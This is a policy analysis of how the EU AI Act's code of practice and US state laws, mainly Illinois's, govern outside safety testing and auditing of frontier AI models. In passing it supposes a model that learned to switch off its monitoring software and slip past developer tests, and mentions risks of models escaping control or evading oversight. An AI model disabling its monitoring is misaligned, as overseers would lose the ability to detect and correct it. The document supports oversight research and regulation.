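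Suppose a developer sells a large model and then trains a cheaper successor. Both score 71 on a test of general ability. The successor scores 40 on hacking tasks, down from 41, and 63 on a biology test, up from 55. If nothing else points to a higher risk, the developer can treat the successor as similarly safe with respect to cyberattacks and skip the outside test for that risk. The developer will struggle to do the same for biological weapons, because an eight-point rise is hard to call negligible.

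To claim the exemption, the developer runs the benchmarks, picks the reference model and judges whether its own model is comparably safe. It must leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know and justify its conclusion in the Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which uses the two appendices to assess eight developers, overstates the requirement when it summarises the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe".

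The rule about other changes also covers only differences that the developer knows of or has reasonable grounds to suspect. If the cheaper successor had learned to switch off its monitoring software, like the model in the earlier hypothetical, a lightweight hacking benchmark probably wouldn't detect it. If the developer's own tests missed it too, the successor would still qualify, and the outside evaluators who might have found the problem would not test it.

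Older models can also serve as references without having gone through the code's process. In 2025 the drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the chapter was meant for. A small new model that scores below o3 could therefore be exempt by comparison. This route is of little use to the leading models of 2026, which are much stronger than anything on the market in July 2025. However, a flagship model that completes the full process can become the reference for its own later variants.

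For the risk it covers, the exemption frees the developer from both the outside test and the duty to give evaluators free access after release. If the whole model counts as similarly safe, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The AI Office would still read the developer's justification, but the public might never learn that no outsider had tested the model.

If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. In the example, if that happened three months after the successor's launch, the successor could be on sale for nine months before anyone outside the company had to test its hacking skills.

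### When a public call finds nobody

A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it tries to appoint qualified ones and fails. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in December and opens a public call in September for evaluators who can test whether it manipulates people. The only two applicants are a university group whose computers are not secure enough for an unreleased model and a consultancy that isn't independent because it gets most of its income from the developer. The developer turns both down and relies on its own tests.

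The developer's framework treats a score of 50 on its manipulation scale as unacceptable. The model scores 44, and the developer normally adds a safety margin of four points, for a total of 48. Without an outside result to check its own against, the developer should add more. A margin of five brings the total to 49 and allows the release, while a margin of seven brings it to 51 and rules the release out. The code requires the developer to account for the uncertainty but doesn't specify by how much, so the developer decides which margin to use.

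The rule is sensible if there is nobody to hire, since it would be strange to keep a model off the market because the right experts don't exist yet. But evaluators must agree to protect confidential information to qualify, and the text doesn't limit how strict the confidentiality agreement may be. A developer could offer terms that a serious evaluator would refuse, then report that it had found nobody qualified. The AI Office would see that explanation in the Model Report, but it would probably learn about the terms only if the evaluator told it.

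### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chain of thought if there is one, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories must also publish their criteria for selecting applicants. Evaluators who were not invited before release can apply under these criteria, but the developer still chooses who gets access.

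The measure also contains the code's clearest protection for evaluators. Signatories may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing a model or publishing the results. A developer that sued an evaluator over an embarrassing paper, or closed its account, would breach this commitment. The evaluator has to meet five conditions to keep the protection:

- It does not deliberately disrupt the service.
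- It does not deliberately access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law.
- It does not use its access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
- It does not use its findings to threaten anyone.
- It follows the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under the last condition, the developer's procedure must state that the developer cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. The developer can ask for longer only if this is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. An evaluator who finds a simple way to get weapons instructions out of a model might have to wait until the developer fixes it, while one who finds that the model flatters its users would normally have no reason to wait beyond the six weeks.

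This is a big improvement over METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post, which OpenAI's lawyers had to approve. But the ban covers only legal and technical retaliation. It doesn't obviously stop a developer from hiring a friendlier evaluator next time, so evaluators would still have to worry about being invited back.

### Does the ban on retaliation protect evaluators before release?

The ban probably does not cover testing before release. It appears in a measure on monitoring after release, and it follows directly from the paragraph on free access to models that are on the market. Appendix 3.5, which covers testing before release, has no equivalent.

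The ban arguably also covers testing before release. It refers to "the independent external evaluators" without specifying when they do their testing. According to the recitals, the code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a developer that can punish evaluators before release will get less honest assessments. Evaluators are also independent only if they are free from the developer's control when they reach their conclusions.

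The rules on test data support the opposite reading. After release, a developer may store and analyse evaluators' results to reduce systemic risk, but before release it may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. These two rules would conflict if Measure 3.5 applied to both groups, so they make sense only if the drafters had separate groups in mind.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) promised pre-release evaluators that they could report results independently and would not face retaliation, such as restrictions on their access. The final text has no such sentence. The drafters may have thought other provisions covered the point, but an evaluator would have trouble arguing that the protection still applies.

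The evaluator who was locked out on the tenth of twenty days would therefore have to rely on the rules about resources and argue that ten days were not adequate time for the test. The developer could reply that twenty days is only an example, or that it cut off the account because of a security concern. The evaluator could report the lockout to the AI Office, but the code gives the evaluator no clear right to regain access.

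Measure 8.3 might also help outside evaluators. It mentions not retaliating against people who learn about systemic risks through work for the developer and give that information to the authorities. Those people could include an evaluator on contract. But the measure lists this as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside staff surveys and the tone set by senior managers, so it is a weaker protection than the ban in Measure 3.5.

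### What the developer must tell the AI Office

Outside evaluators' findings reach the regulator through the Model Report. A signatory must give the regulator this report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. A developer could still comply if evaluators had no influence, but it would have to say so in writing.

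Measure 7.3 requires the report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. That should include outside evaluators' results, so a developer that left out a damaging finding would breach the commitment even if it was entitled to keep the finding from the public. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received. The developer can choose instead to have the evaluators describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office. Evaluators would be better off if it did, because they could explain what they had asked for and not received.

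Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include any available reports from its outside evaluators in its Model Report, as long as doing so respects confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". The developer must also explain why it chose its evaluators or, if it used none, which exemption it relied on.

The word "available" matters because the measure doesn't require a developer to wait for an unfinished report. The AI Office may also let a developer that is acting in good faith send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still file an interim version with its reasons for going ahead, but the evaluators' reports and the description of their access can come later. Customers could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office reads the evaluators' reports.

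The public gets less information. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it does not specifically have to mention the outside evaluators.

### What the developer still decides

The developer chooses its evaluators and applies the qualification criteria itself. The second draft envisaged a list of assessors recognised by the AI Office, and developers who used an assessor on the list would not have had to justify their choice. The final chapter contains no such list. A developer can pick whichever qualified evaluator it finds easiest to work with, provided it can explain the choice in terms of qualifications.

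The developer also makes the first judgement about what access is adequate. Many items in Appendix 3.4 are qualified by "as appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. An evaluator may think it needs the model's activations while the developer thinks the chain of thought is enough. The chapter has no procedure for settling such a disagreement before release.

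Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It writes the criteria, sets the safety margin and applies both, and it has promised to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The outside result must reach the people making that decision, who may weigh it as they see fit. The second draft would have made developers record any disagreement with an evaluator's conclusions. The final text requires them to state only whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision, which they can do in more general terms.

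### How the duty changed between drafts

The code's first draft, which the European Commission published on 14 November 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and gave the AI Office and outside evaluators as examples of who might do it. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* presented this as a new feature of the code. The drafters were less certain than the draft's wording suggested, and asked for comments on when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive and on what makes an evaluator appropriate.

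According to the drafters' notes on the second draft, developers objected that there were too few established evaluators for a strict mandate, and feared that it would turn into a system of pre-release approval. Other groups wanted mandatory testing. The second draft, from December 2024, limited the duty to risks where the developer couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself.

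| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing, with no listed exemptions | Only if the developer can't rule out added risk or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is similarly safe or no qualified evaluator can be appointed |
| Protection for those evaluators | None specified | No retaliation; independent reporting | No explicit ban on retaliation |
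| Publishing tests done after release | No time limit | Permitted after 60 days' notice, as a suggested target | Developer can delay for up to 30 business days, save in exceptional cases |

Both the second draft and the final text excuse a model from outside evaluation if it is no riskier than an existing one, but they differ on which existing models count. The second draft let a developer use any comparable model on the EU market as the reference, including a competitor's. The final text requires the developer to know the reference model in enough detail to judge it, so in practice the reference is usually one of the developer's own models or one whose parameters are public.

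The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, made the duty firmer. techUK (2025), a British trade association, told its members that companies releasing models with systemic risk would need to use independent outside experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft's safeguards were much weaker overall than the first draft's, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

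*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, opposes a mandate. It cites Recital 114 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that lets developers choose between internal and external testing as appropriate, and argues that the code shouldn't demand more than the law. It also argues that a mandate would use up limited safety resources without clear benefit, because there are few expert evaluators and no established way to tell whether their tests are valid. It proposes that the code only encourage outside testing, and only when a model poses additional risks, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and a qualified evaluator is available.

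Those conditions would have let the companies that matter most avoid the duty, because large developers employ some of the best evaluators in the world and could nearly always say they had enough expertise. The submission also treats outside testing mainly as a way to fill gaps in a developer's knowledge, but outside testing is also needed because a company under pressure to release may judge its own results too kindly.

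The legal objection is stronger, since the Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators. But signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that prefers internal testing can try to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act in another way.

interface, a European technology policy think tank, argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It thought this would give new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market. If evaluators are scarce partly because nobody has to hire them, then waiting for more of them before introducing a mandate could take a very long time. The final text follows a similar approach, down to the 20-business-day public call, but adds the exemption for similarly safe models. It also lacks the accreditation scheme that interface wanted the AI Office to set up.

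The second draft suggested numerical targets, such as giving outside evaluators access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The final text drops these targets but keeps the 20 business days for testing.

### A proposal to define adequate access

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access that would make the code's wording more concrete. The levels depend on what kind of access evaluators have to the model and how much they know about it. The paper compares test lengths separately.

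Black-box access may include the chain of thought as well as the model's replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything, including activations and gradients, and can train the model further to see what it might do if someone else controlled it. The proposal matches each level to one of the three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate".

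| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative methods | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

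Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. With more information and time, they are also less likely to overstate a risk. But deeper access creates security risks and more work for the developer. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and someone with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Developers also need staff to set up the access and supervise it.

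The proposal suggests controlling these risks with temporary accounts, escorts and software interfaces that let evaluators examine the model's internals without copying its parameters. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI worked under some similar restrictions later in 2026, so these safeguards can work, at least on a small scale.

The lowest access level, AL1, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the code. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. If evaluators must meet that standard, access that matches only best practice will often be too little. Many of the minor updates for which the proposal recommends AL1 would also count as similarly safe, so the developer wouldn't need an outside evaluator for them.

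The levels are also preliminary, and what they describe will change as methods improve. They have no legal force unless the AI Office adopts them. An evaluator could still use them now when negotiating with a developer, by asking which level the developer is offering and why a model with a large jump in capabilities should get only AL1.

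## Who can enforce the EU rules against a developer?

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to DATUREX's *Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the text. The Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. National authorities enforce other parts of the Act, but neither they nor an outside evaluator can bring a case under it over how a developer tested its model.

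### How the code connects to the law

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties that Article 55 sets for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The promise to use outside evaluators appears only in the code.

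A developer that breaks its promise to an evaluator hasn't automatically broken the law, because the code of practice is not part of the AI Act. The Commission can fine developers for infringing the Act, so to fine a signatory for shutting an evaluator out, it would probably have to show that the developer's testing or risk assessment fell short of Article 55. The broken promise would be good evidence, because the developer chose the code as its way of complying. Article 89 also lets the AI Office monitor whether developers keep to the code (ai-act-law.eu).

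According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the code brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Act doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine, so a broken commitment could conceivably make it larger.

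The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A developer that hasn't signed the code must still meet Article 55, by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". It could submit its own test results and argue that its testing was thorough enough. Because it hasn't made the code's promises to evaluators, an evaluator it locked out would have only contractual rights. However, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which non-signatories will receive more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The AI Office could use such a request to ask Meta why it thinks internal testing is enough.

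### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate them, order changes and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Six days earlier, amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the Commission's powers over models. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks the passages the Omnibus changed, marks none in Article 92 (evaluations), Article 93 (corrective measures) or Article 101 (fines).

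The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems under its direct supervision, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports powers to carry out inspections, apply seals, and charge penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers don't extend to the rules on models, so an inspector who may visit a company to look into its chatbot has no such power to look into the testing of the underlying model.

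For models, the Commission would normally begin with a request under Article 91, which lets it require a developer to produce documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

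*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the access that the European Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but it can include source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything an employee can reach. Developers may not impose technical limits that materially impede the test, and the Commission can make them switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. By comparison, METR's researchers at Anthropic generally can't see details of model architecture, and they work on Anthropic's computers.

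The Commission can pick experts from a standing list, use ordinary public procurement, or directly appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement. A developer may object to an expert but has no veto.

The independence test could make it harder for evaluators who gained their experience by working with developers, including the best-known ones, to work for the regulator. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. If the AI Office wanted Apollo Research to test a Google model in the summer of 2027, it would have to weigh Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, even though OpenAI had nothing to do with the test. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but Article 68, which sets the independence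 requirement, demands "independence from any provider".

Appointed experts must also keep sensitive information confidential. They can see more than METR can at Anthropic, but they can't publish as freely.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The clause that lets the Commission demand compliance mentions only Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of EU representatives, and not Article 55. The Commission would therefore probably have to evaluate a model before ordering the developer to finish an outside test, or make the test a condition of staying on the market.

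Article 93 offers a more promising route for evaluators. Before ordering anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer may offer commitments to address the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. If a developer offered to readmit an evaluator for the remaining days of a test, and the Commission accepted this as a way of addressing the risk, the developer would be legally bound to keep that promise. Nobody has tried this yet, and an outside test may not count as a risk-reduction measure.

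The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. The 3% ceiling in Article 101 also applies to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives 1% for those breaches. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

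### Refusing the Commission and refusing an evaluator

A developer that denies the Commission access to a model for an evaluation commits an offence, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the developer tested it badly. The same applies if the developer turns away an expert the Commission appointed, because the expert acts on the Commission's behalf.

Article 101 does not list refusing a private evaluator as an offence. The Commission would have to argue that the refusal left the developer in breach of Article 55, and the developer could answer that its own tests were adequate.

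Suppose a researcher tests a model in March under an agreement with its developer, and the developer ends her access after a week without penalty. In September the Commission appoints her to evaluate the same model. If the developer cuts off her access again, it risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. It faces that risk only because she is now using the Commission's right of access, which she loses when her appointment ends.

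### Who can start a case?

The Commission can act on its own initiative, after a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI 14 enforcement of the AI Act*. The AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool and a general complaint tool.

| Route | Who can use it | Covers a developer's testing of its model? |
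|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaint | Companies that provide AI systems built on the model | Yes |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, which has 60 experts | Yes, for systemic risks |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the developer | Yes; reports can be anonymous |
| General complaint tool | Anyone | No |

The companies with a formal right to complain are unlikely to know much about pre-release testing, and they depend on the developer they would be accusing. A company that complains has to give its name, and PPC Land notes that the Commission keeps the file for ten years and that the accused developer can gain access to it. However, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing any proceedings that its complaint started.

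The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to organisations and individuals, but it excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on models, so evaluators can't use it to report breaches of those duties. A testing nonprofit can't use the downstream channel either unless it also offers an AI system built on the developer's model.

The EU's whistleblower tool comes closest to giving evaluators a way to report a developer. The Commission launched it at the end of November 2025, after the experts who led the drafting of the code had asked for such a channel (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It is open to contractors as well as employees, and AIWI, which publishes guidance for AI whistleblowers, says people outside the EU can use it too. A researcher at METR or Apollo who learned of a lockout through work could probably report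 it this way, as an individual.

Not everyone who can use the reporting tool is legally protected. AIWI explains that the EU's rules against retaliation cover only people whose contracts fall under EU law and whose disclosures qualify. METR is based in California and Apollo in London, so many of their researchers would probably have to rely on anonymity, which offers little protection when only two or three people could have made the disclosure.

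An evaluator can also write to the AI Office or to a member of the scientific panel. Article 92 specifically lists an alert from the panel as a reason to investigate a model, so persuading the panel could help. But the evaluator has no right to a reply and, unlike a downstream complainant, no right to be heard before the Commission drops the matter. It has enforceable standing, in the sense used earlier, only if the Commission chooses to enforce the developer's duty.

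### The lockout under EU law

Suppose now that the developer that locked out its evaluator had signed the code and plans to release the model in a week.

The developer has probably broken the code's promise of adequate time and access, and the Commission could use that to argue a breach of Article 55. If the developer also leaves the false log entry out of its Model Report, it breaks the code again. Article 101 makes it an offence to mislead the regulator, but only in answer to a request under Article 91. The AI Office could close that gap by formally asking the developer for every result from outside evaluators. If the developer still omitted the log entry, it could then be fined for the omission alone.

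The AI Office might not learn about the lockout in time, because the Model Report isn't due until the model is released. Before then, the office would most likely hear about it from the evaluator or a worried employee.

If the evaluator warns the AI Office at once, the law allows a fast response. The Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. The rules set no minimum notice period, so an order could arrive within the week. But the Commission would have to block a release based on ten days of testing, while the developer insisted that the test setup had caused the behaviour.

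The ordinary procedure is slower. Suppose the AI Office learns of the lockout on release day, gives the developer two weeks to answer questions, spends a week consulting the Board and ordering access, and then tests the model for 20 business days. It would finish seven weeks after release, and only then could it ask the developer to fix anything based on the evaluation. It could save two weeks by investigating a systemic risk directly, which doesn't require a failed information request first.

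A fine would take even longer. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the developer can then go to court. None of these steps restores the evaluator's account. The Commission could appoint the evaluator to finish the test, but would first have to consider the evaluator's contract with the developer it would be investigating.

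### What the Commission has done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some questions concerned safety, security and, explicitly, independent external evaluations. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

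More than 30 companies received a separate set of questions about copyright and training data. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from over 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but described the replies as being about safety, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their use of outside evaluators. Receiving a request does not prove wrongdoing.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request about AI systems. But model developers can be fined under Article 101 for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

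On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. Such contracts would give evaluators a source of income other than the developers.

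Legal and press commentary up to early December reported no fine, no model evaluation under Article 92 and no corrective order against a model developer.

Staffing may explain some of the caution. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. In May 2026 Christoph still described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the Commission was hiring by the time enforcement began. But few people can evaluate frontier models, and the developers want them too.

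### A confidential file or public pressure?

An evaluator's finding arguably has more effect when a regulator has it than when it only appears in a public report. Developers that sign the code have agreed to give the AI Office a Model Report without the commercial redactions that weakened METR's November report on Anthropic. The AI Office can compare several developers' submissions and require them to answer follow-up questions. A finding also stays useful after press coverage ends, because the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

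Christoph finds the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, an encouraging precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. If AI developers react the same way, the August requests may already have improved the treatment of outside evaluators without anyone outside the companies noticing.

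But the Commission opened those platform cases publicly, whereas it hasn't named the recipients of the AI requests, so a developer that has neglected outside testing faces no embarrassment unless the Commission goes further. Christoph also warns that the AI Office will lose credibility if it relies on informal engagement, and that developers will adjust their compliance spending accordingly. He adds that the platform team had a larger staff and years of experience in competition law.

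There are few examples of public pressure working on AI developers, but the prospect of a critical report seems to have gotten the Hugging Face investigators more time and data at OpenAI. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows what the August questions have achieved. An evaluator with a worrying result would probably do best to send it to the AI Office and publish whatever its agreement allows, since the AI Office can demand the missing evidence and readers can ask the office why it hasn't done so.

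## What do US state laws require of outside auditors?

Illinois is the only US state that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the audit duty begins in January 2028. California and New York regulate the same companies but only require them to disclose how much outsiders were involved in their testing. None of the three states requires a developer to let outsiders test a model before release.

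### Which companies the Illinois law covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages.

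Only large developers need an auditor. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $300 million in annual revenue and a model as capable as the leading developers' must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor. The act's main penalty clause also names only large developers, so the start-up apparently wouldn't face those penalties even if it hid an incident.

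The Illinois act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. These resemble three of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must consider. The act doesn't list the fourth, manipulation of people at scale.

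From 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased models and the use of third parties to assess risks. Another topic is the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An Illinois audit can therefore cover internal use, which the EU code's outside testing doesn't cover.

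### What the auditor checks

A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to follow the framework, publish transparency reports and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Illinois's AI safety act doesn't require the auditor to check compliance with the duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, because those duties are in sections the audit doesn't cover. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering the act's obligations in general.

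The auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to test a model or to judge whether the developer's tests were good.

The ban on misleading statements could lead the auditor to examine the model itself more closely. Suppose a developer's website claims that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. An auditor checking that claim would want to see the test results, and might ask for better tests if the results were thin. But the ban excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an auditor could reasonably stop after confirming that the company had some basis for the claim.

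### Who can be an auditor, and what it can see

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had brought in a few specialists for earlier work could probably qualify. The auditor must also follow best practices and "generally accepted auditing standards", a term used in financial auditing. The act doesn't identify any standard written for safety frameworks.

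Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but it's less clear whether a large consulting contract or free computing credits would. The EU code's definition of independence is broader, because it also rules out operational and management dependence.

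The auditor has a legal right of access, which METR and Apollo lack in their agreements with US developers. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. Test logs, internal messages about a release and safety committee minutes could all qualify.

The clause mentions materials but not models or staff interviews, although in Chiodo's experience auditors need access to people more than to documents. The auditor could argue that it can't assess whether senior staff have real authority over safety without talking to them. The act also sets no minimum length for the audit and, unlike the EU code, gives no example of how long is enough.

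Developers may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They can require the auditor to work on their premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and limit its note-taking. An auditor might have to read thousands of pages there without keeping copies. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring under somewhat similar restrictions, so such rules don't necessarily prevent a useful audit.

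### What the report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power to do the job.

The report must also list the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest, the methods, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, all of which help readers judge the audit. Unless the developer redacts the description of that information, a reader should be able to tell whether the auditor saw test records or only policy documents. The lead auditor must sign the report.

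The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act.

Both offices may ask for access to the report, but the act gives them only the redacted version, so state officials start with the same text that anyone can read on the website. The AI Office is in a much better position because it receives unredacted Model Reports.

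The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so it seems to have expected officials to obtain some anyway. The Attorney General could presumably demand one during an investigation or lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

The developer makes the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, so the Attorney General could argue that a developer that cut a finding because it was unfavourable had failed to publish a compliant report.

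But the Attorney General would need some reason to suspect this. The auditor knows what the developer removed, but the act gives it no right to comment on the redactions, and its confidentiality agreement may forbid such comments. METR and Apollo can both comment on redactions. An Illinois auditor has a stronger right than they do to see documents, but may have less freedom to talk about what it saw.

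### When a company follows a weak framework

Suppose two developers each release three models in 2028. Under the first developer's framework, a model counts as dangerous only if it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a biological weapon. The company tests each of its three models for this with one short quiz, files the scores and sends them to the right executive.

The second developer's framework promises 12 tests per model, two of them by outside evaluators. The company skips two of the 36 tests before a rushed launch.

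The auditor would probably report that the first developer had substantially complied. It might have to report the second developer's missing tests as a material deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty against that developer for breaking its own framework. A reader of only the two summaries could easily conclude that the first developer was safer.

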